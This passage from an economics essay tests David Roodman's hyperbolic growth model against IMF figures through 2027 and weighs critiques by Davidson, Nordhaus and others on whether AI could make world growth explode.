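At the 2019 level of output, the fitted equation gives growth of 7.1 percent a year, but actual growth that year was 2.9 percent. The simple rule gives 6.5 percent for an end date in 2047. The equation's figure is higher mainly because random shocks slightly delay the end date in Roodman's model, so growth has to be slightly faster for output to reach infinity by 2047.

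### The years after the fit

Roodman's data end in 2019, so data from later years can test the fit without having influenced it. If output had followed the curve that ends in 2047, it would be 68 percent larger in 2026 than in 2019.

Roodman used estimates of world growth from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to extend his series through the 2010s. The Sofia Globe's *IMF October 2025 World Economic Outlook* (2025) gives growth of 3.3 percent for 2024. According to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026), the IMF now puts growth at 3.5 percent for 2025 and forecasts 3.1 percent for 2026 and 3.4 percent for 2027.

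| Year | IMF figure | Growth on the curve that ends in 2047 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.3% | 7.9% |
| 2025 | 3.5% | 8.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 3.1% | 8.6% |
| 2027 (forecast) | 3.4% | 9.1% |

Growth from 2024 to 2026 adds up to about 10 percent, so the economy would have had to grow by 11 percent a year from 2020 to 2023 to be on the curve in 2026. Actual growth in those years, which began with the pandemic recession, was far lower.

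The slower growth doesn't formally refute the model, but only because the model allows for shocks of about 10 percentage points a year. If output has grown by 3 percent a year since 2019, it would be 23 percent larger in 2026, and the preferred fit gives about a one-in-six chance of output that low or lower. But growth of 3.3, 3.5 and 3.1 percent in successive years does not look like the result of such large shocks. With its parameters unchanged, the same fit would now have a median end date of about 2051.

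### A lull, a lasting change or the wrong curve

The slowdown may be temporary. Roodman finds it hard to rule out that steady growth is a departure of a century or so from the long acceleration. His series shows an earlier slow period from 1 to 1000 CE, when output grew by about 0.04 percent a year, roughly a quarter of what the fitted curve implies for an economy of that size. Growth later recovered and overtook the curve.

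That example is weaker than it looks, partly because the ancient figures are poor. Output also rose by only about half during those thousand years, whereas it has risen almost ninefold since 1960. A ninefold increase without any acceleration counts much more heavily against a model in which growth depends on size than a long period with hardly any growth does.

Another explanation is that falling birth rates broke the loop between people and ideas. Scott Alexander argued this in his 2019 essay on the cancelled singularity, crediting most of the ideas to Paul Christiano. In the industrial economy, extra output increasingly went into machines instead of feeding more people. A tractor can do the work of many farmhands, but it doesn't produce new ideas, so the economy kept growing without accelerating.

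The timing seems to fit, since population and output both grew fastest in the 1960s. In Roodman's figures, slower population growth accounts for slightly more than half of the fall in output growth between the 1960s and the 2010s, and slower growth in income per person accounts for the rest. But most of the population effect is arithmetic, because total output grows more slowly when fewer people join the economy each year, even if the supply of ideas is unaffected.

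Falling births should take longer to affect the supply of ideas. A child who was not born in 1970 would hardly have invented anything before the 1990s. The world had two and a half times as many people in 2019 as in 1960, so it had far more potential inventors. Falling births alone can't explain why growth stopped accelerating so soon. Ideas must also have become harder to find, as Alexander mentions.

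Tom Davidson puts the break earlier, with people no longer having more children as they got richer from about 1880, and growth in the leading economies no longer increasing from around 1900. World growth kept rising until about 1960, which is possible because poorer countries were catching up and their populations were growing quickly. If so, the acceleration had already ended in the leading economies when the 1960 paper on doomsday appeared, but this was not visible in the world total for two generations. This argument is more convincing than one with a single break in 1960, because it leaves time for the number of inventors to matter.

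A third possibility is that the power law was never right. If history consists of a few separate jumps in growth, a smooth curve through the record will be too low just after a jump and too high later. The table of decades shows this pattern. On this reading, the lack of acceleration since 1960 needs no special explanation, because growth should be roughly constant between jumps. The fall from 5 percent to about 3 percent still needs explaining, though the end of postwar catch-up could be part of the reason.

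Some readers of these forecasts suspect that official figures miss much of the value of new products, so true growth may still be accelerating. Davidson doubts that this could explain the gap between the fit and recent growth. Statisticians faced the same problem in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, so correcting for it might raise the older growth rates too. He also thinks economists' estimates of what people would pay for free services such as email are too small to make a large difference. To close the gap in 2019, the correction would have to add about four percentage points to that year's growth.

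The three readings imply different futures. If the slowdown since 1960 is a lull, growth should speed up again without any new cause. If growth depended on a rising population, it should slow further as population levels off, unless something else starts to produce ideas. Roodman describes this further slowing as the reasonable conventional forecast, with world growth settling at 2.5 percent a year or less. If growth comes in separate jumps, it could stay near its present rate until the next jump, which the fitted curve does not date. A few years of growth slightly above 3 percent are consistent with all three readings.

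### Davidson's reasons for limited trust

Davidson studied Roodman's model while working on his own report about explosive growth. The model gives a 50 percent chance that world output will grow by at least 30 percent a year by 2043. He at first thought this forecast deserved more weight than the usual ones, which assume steady growth. He changed his mind because semi-endogenous models can explain the steady growth too, and because Roodman's theory relies on the link from output to population that the demographic transition broke.

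Roodman's model with several inputs can also explode when population is constant, but Davidson points out that this takes more extreme parameter values, which are hard to reconcile with the growth of the last hundred years.

Davidson's other main objection is to the model's starting point. Its median forecast for 2020 was growth of about 7 percent, while the leading economies had recently grown by about 2 percent a year. The growth rate must double about 1.8 times to go from 2 to 7 percent and another 1.8 times to reach 24 percent, so the model starts halfway to explosive growth, measured in doublings.

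It also skips the slower half of the rise in the growth rate. With B = 0.55, output has to grow 3.5-fold for the growth rate to double, which takes much longer when growth is slow. Under the simple rule, the growth rate takes about 65 years to rise from 2 to 7 percent and about 18 years to rise from 7 to 24 percent.

Davidson tested how much this matters by forcing the model to start from lower growth in 2020. The table compares his results with the simple rule, which leaves out random shocks and uncertainty about the parameters.

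| Growth in 2020 | First year of 30% growth, by the simple rule | Davidson's median |
|---|---|---|
| 7% (unadjusted) | 2040 | 2043 |
| 3.5% | 2066 | about 2075 |
| 2% | 2105 | 2110 or later |

He got 2110 by multiplying the growth rate at every step by two sevenths. Another method gave dates between 2120 and 2140. He doesn't claim that the adjusted models are better, since they will be too pessimistic if recent growth has been unusually slow. But he gives them more weight than the original model for the next few decades.

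The 2 percent starting rate is questionable because it is the recent growth rate of the leading economies, while the model describes the whole world. If we start from the IMF's figure of 3.1 percent for world growth in 2026, the simple rule gives 2078 as the first year of 30 percent growth. Even if we keep the power law and its exponent, replacing the fitted growth rate with the actual one delays the predicted date of explosive growth by more than 30 years.

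He also rejects an argument that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) should arrive by the 2040s. The argument's premises are that history makes 30 percent growth likely by then and that only advanced AI could plausibly achieve it. But the model's forecast assumes that the loop between output and inventors is already working. If the loop stopped with the demographic transition and only AI can restart it, the model can't predict when that will happen. It can at most suggest what growth might look like afterwards.

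Roodman's model may not describe an economy run by AI, because such an economy would differ from one in which people have more children. Software can be copied, and running an AI system may cost more or less than supporting a human researcher. People may also not want to hand over some tasks. Davidson concludes that the model is useful as a sign that growth could accelerate dramatically, but for little else. This seems about right, since for half a century world economic growth has not accelerated as the model describes.

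### What the infinity could stand for

Several authors treat the infinity as a sign that the equation will stop working, and they draw conclusions about what will happen instead. Johansen and Sornette interpret it as a change of regime and compare it to a coin spinning on a table. In an idealized equation, the coin's motion speeds up without limit as it settles, becoming infinitely fast at a definite moment. In practice, friction and air stop the coin just before then. Although the infinity never happens, the equation still correctly predicts an abrupt change at about that time.

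They suggest several regimes that could follow. Humanity could fall into a severe recession as it damages the environment it depends on. It could move to an economy in balance with nature, in which people pursue knowledge more than material goods. Settling other planets could also start a new period of acceleration, with another end date centuries later. They argue that further inventions of the usual kind can't prevent the change, because invention helps drive the curve towards infinity.

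The coin is a poor guide to the date of such a change. Physicists know about friction from other evidence and can calculate when it will matter, but the power law for population or output contains nothing that corresponds to friction. Bellina and colleagues argue that because the equation leaves out resources and every other outside limit, the date at which it becomes infinite has practically no connection to the date at which limits will slow growth. They consider it a coincidence that an older fit to output ended in 2005, close to the financial crisis of 2008.

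The cause of the population slowdown is also a problem for this interpretation. Johansen and Sornette treat slower population growth since 1970 as the first sign of the new regime. But growth slowed because families had fewer children as they became richer, which most economists would not call friction or a shortage of space. The slowdown began decades before the predicted date, and the equation does not include its cause.

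The infinity also disappears in models where growth happens in separate steps. Bellina and colleagues add that we can run such a model past the supposed end date, where nothing special happens. Roodman thinks this changes little, because output would still become enormous.

He considers two other omissions more important. In his model, the shares of output that people invest hardly respond to circumstances, but people would change their behaviour if growth rose to 30 percent a year or resources began to run out. The model also ignores energy, although the flow of usable energy from the sun and the Earth's interior ultimately limits production, unless people come to value things that take almost no energy to make.

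Roodman's simulation of resource depletion shows what a limit might do. Output begins to explode and then falls to zero. Resources renew by 0.1 percent a year, and production uses up an amount equal to 1 percent of output. At first the slow increase in resources brings the explosion forward by about 1,000 years, but then production uses them up much faster than they can recover.

Roodman chose the numbers as an illustration and hopes that this scenario is unrealistic. He thinks the simulation shows that a theory of accelerating growth doesn't have to predict infinity, so an impossible prediction from a simplified version is no reason to reject the whole theory. More broadly, he concludes that the human economy is unstable and could boom or collapse.

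The theory supports that lesson better than the historical fit does. In the preferred fit, the chance that output shrinks away instead of exploding is about 10^−69, so the possibility of collapse comes entirely from mechanisms Roodman added to the theory. Growth since 1950 is also some evidence against instability, at least over decades, because the economy has gone through oil crises, wars and a pandemic without a lasting collapse or takeoff.

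### How AI could restore the loop

Alexander ended his essay by suggesting that AI could make economic growth accelerate again. If AI systems can do research, people can spend money to add researchers without waiting for the population to grow. Higher output would pay for more AI systems, and their research would raise output further.

The historical fits contain no data on whether AI systems can replace human inventors, or how quickly, so those questions have to be answered with evidence about AI. Roodman's last observation is from 2019, and his exponent comes from a record in which people did nearly all the inventing. The fits describe growth during a period when more output led to more inventors.

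A simple model shows why the idea is plausible. Suppose that machines can do all work, that K is the number of machines, and that output is A · K, where A is the state of technology. If people invest a constant share s of output in more machines, and we ignore wear, then

growth rate of K = s · A

With constant technology, the economy grows exponentially. If technology improves by a fixed percentage each year, the growth rate rises by the same percentage. Growth accelerates without limit, but output is finite at every date, as in Ronald Lee's model. If machines also do the research, technology improves faster as their number grows, and output becomes infinite at a finite date.

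In this model, the explosion can still happen even if ideas become harder to find. Johansen and Sornette work through a similar case, in which the workforce grows in proportion to capital. Their solution always has an end date, because the number of researchers eventually rises faster than the difficulty of research, though a steeper rise in difficulty slows the approach to that date.

The result is different if people can't keep adding computers. Suppose that the number of computers is fixed, and that better software lets them do the work of more researchers, in proportion to A. In the rule for ideas from the earlier section on theory, the number of researchers then becomes A itself, which gives

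growth rate of A = g · A^(ψ + φ − 1)

Growth accelerates only if ψ + φ is above 1. If φ is −2.1, as Bloom and colleagues estimate, and ψ is 1, the sum is −1.1 and growth would slow down. Their estimate is for research in general, and software may be easier or harder to improve. But the example shows that having AI systems do research isn't enough to bring back acceleration. The feedback also has to be strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, or people have to be able to keep building more machines.

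### Bottlenecks and physical limits

The simple model also assumes that machines can do everything. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, examined what happens when they can't. In his example, replacing two pilots with one doubles the output per pilot, but replacing the last one removes the need for human labour altogether. As long as some tasks require people, the supply of people can limit the whole economy.

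Whether it does depends on how easily producers can replace labour with computers and software, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. When the price of computing falls, producers spend a larger share of their budget on it if the elasticity is above 1, and a smaller share if the elasticity is below 1. In an extreme case, every house would need one design and one year of a carpenter's work. Free designs would make houses cheaper, but the number of carpenters would still determine how many houses get built.

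In Nordhaus's model, technology makes computing capital more productive at a constant, rapid rate. With an elasticity above 1, capital's share of income approaches 100 percent and growth keeps rising. With an elasticity below 1, computing eventually becomes irrelevant to growth, and output grows only as fast as the workforce. He simulated an economy with a constant workforce, an elasticity of 1.25 and computing capital that becomes 10 percent more productive every year. Growth became explosive after about 70 years. Wages soared too, because output grew much faster than workers' share of it shrank.

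Nordhaus calls this outcome a singularity, which he defines for practical purposes as growth above 20 percent a year. But his equation has no end date, because technology in his model improves at a fixed rate and the machines don't do research.

He is less worried about physical limits than Roodman is. The early computer ENIAC used about 55 watts for each calculation per second, and the energy needed per calculation has since fallen by a factor of roughly ten trillion. If efficiency can improve as fast as output grows, a limited supply of energy need not stop growth. Computing is an unusually favourable example, though, and nobody has achieved anything similar for heating a house or making steel.

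Physical limits rule out infinite output, but they are a much weaker objection to a period of very fast growth. On the curve that ends in 2047, growth reaches 30 percent a year when output is about 16 times its 2019 level. An economy that large might strain the supply of energy or minerals, but the fact that infinite output is impossible doesn't show that such an economy is.

### Nordhaus's tests

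Nordhaus also looked for signs that the American economy was approaching such an acceleration, starting with consumer spending. If consumers spend a growing share of their money on the products whose prices fall fastest, the fast-improving industries make up more of the economy and total growth rises. In data on 89 categories of spending since 1929, he found that the categories with the fastest price declines tended to lose a little of their share instead, which reduced growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

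He then carried out six tests on production:

| Test | What Nordhaus found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Can capital easily replace labour? | The elasticity is close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Is productivity growth rising? | It peaked in the 1950s and was about 1% a year from 2000 to 2014 | Negative |
| Is capital's share of income rising? | Yes, by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
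| Is capital growing faster than output? | No, the ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Is computing and other information capital a rising share of all capital? | Yes, but computers themselves have recently lost share | Positive |
| Do the figures hide faster growth? | Productivity has not sped up broadly in industries outside information technology | Negative |

He extended the trends in the two positive results to see when they would reach the level at which growth takes off in his simulation. Capital's share of income would reach 80 percent around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to reach a similar share of all capital. He concluded that a singularity was not near.

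These tests are good evidence that computers had not made the American economy accelerate by about 2015, but they are much weaker as a forecast. Extending the recent rise in capital's share in a straight line assumes that nothing will speed up, which is the point in dispute. The data also come from one country and end before today's AI systems existed. Since Nordhaus's model does not include machines that do research, the tests would detect feedback from such machines only once it had begun to affect productivity or investment across the economy.

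His measures are still useful because they separate possible causes of faster growth. A rise in world output for a year or two could come from a recovery or a building boom. A lasting acceleration driven by AI should also raise productivity growth, including in industries that use AI but don't produce it.

### AI in the growth figures for 2026

AI has begun to affect world growth, mainly through investment. Khaleej Times reports that in October 2026 the IMF attributed the slight improvement in its forecasts largely to continued strong investment in AI infrastructure. This investment offset much of the damage from a war in the Middle East that had kept oil above $100 a barrel. The IMF also listed a reassessment of AI's profitability among the main risks, because it could make investment and asset prices fall sharply.

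The war does not explain why growth is so far below the fitted curve. *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (Global Times, 2026) reports an IMF estimate that the energy shock will reduce world growth by about 0.3 percentage points in 2026. Without the shock, growth would be about 3.4 percent, still far below the curve's 8.6 percent. The article also reports that the IMF sees growth shifting towards countries that supply AI hardware and away from those that depend on imported energy, rather than the world economy simply slowing or accelerating.

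The investment boom shows that companies are turning a growing amount of output into computing capacity, which is only one part of the proposed loop. The loop also requires those computers to produce ideas that raise output enough to pay for still more computers. Figures for total growth can't show whether this is happening, because a new data centre counts towards output in the year it is built, even if its computers never contribute to a discovery.

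The forecasts for individual countries are consistent with an investment boom. The largest AI-related upgrades include those for countries that supply hardware, such as South Korea, Malaysia and Thailand. The IMF expects the United States, which is building much of the infrastructure, to grow by only 2.3 percent in both 2026 and 2027, partly because it imports so much of the equipment. If AI research were already restoring the old feedback on a large scale, we would expect growth to rise in the countries that use the computers as well as in those that make them.
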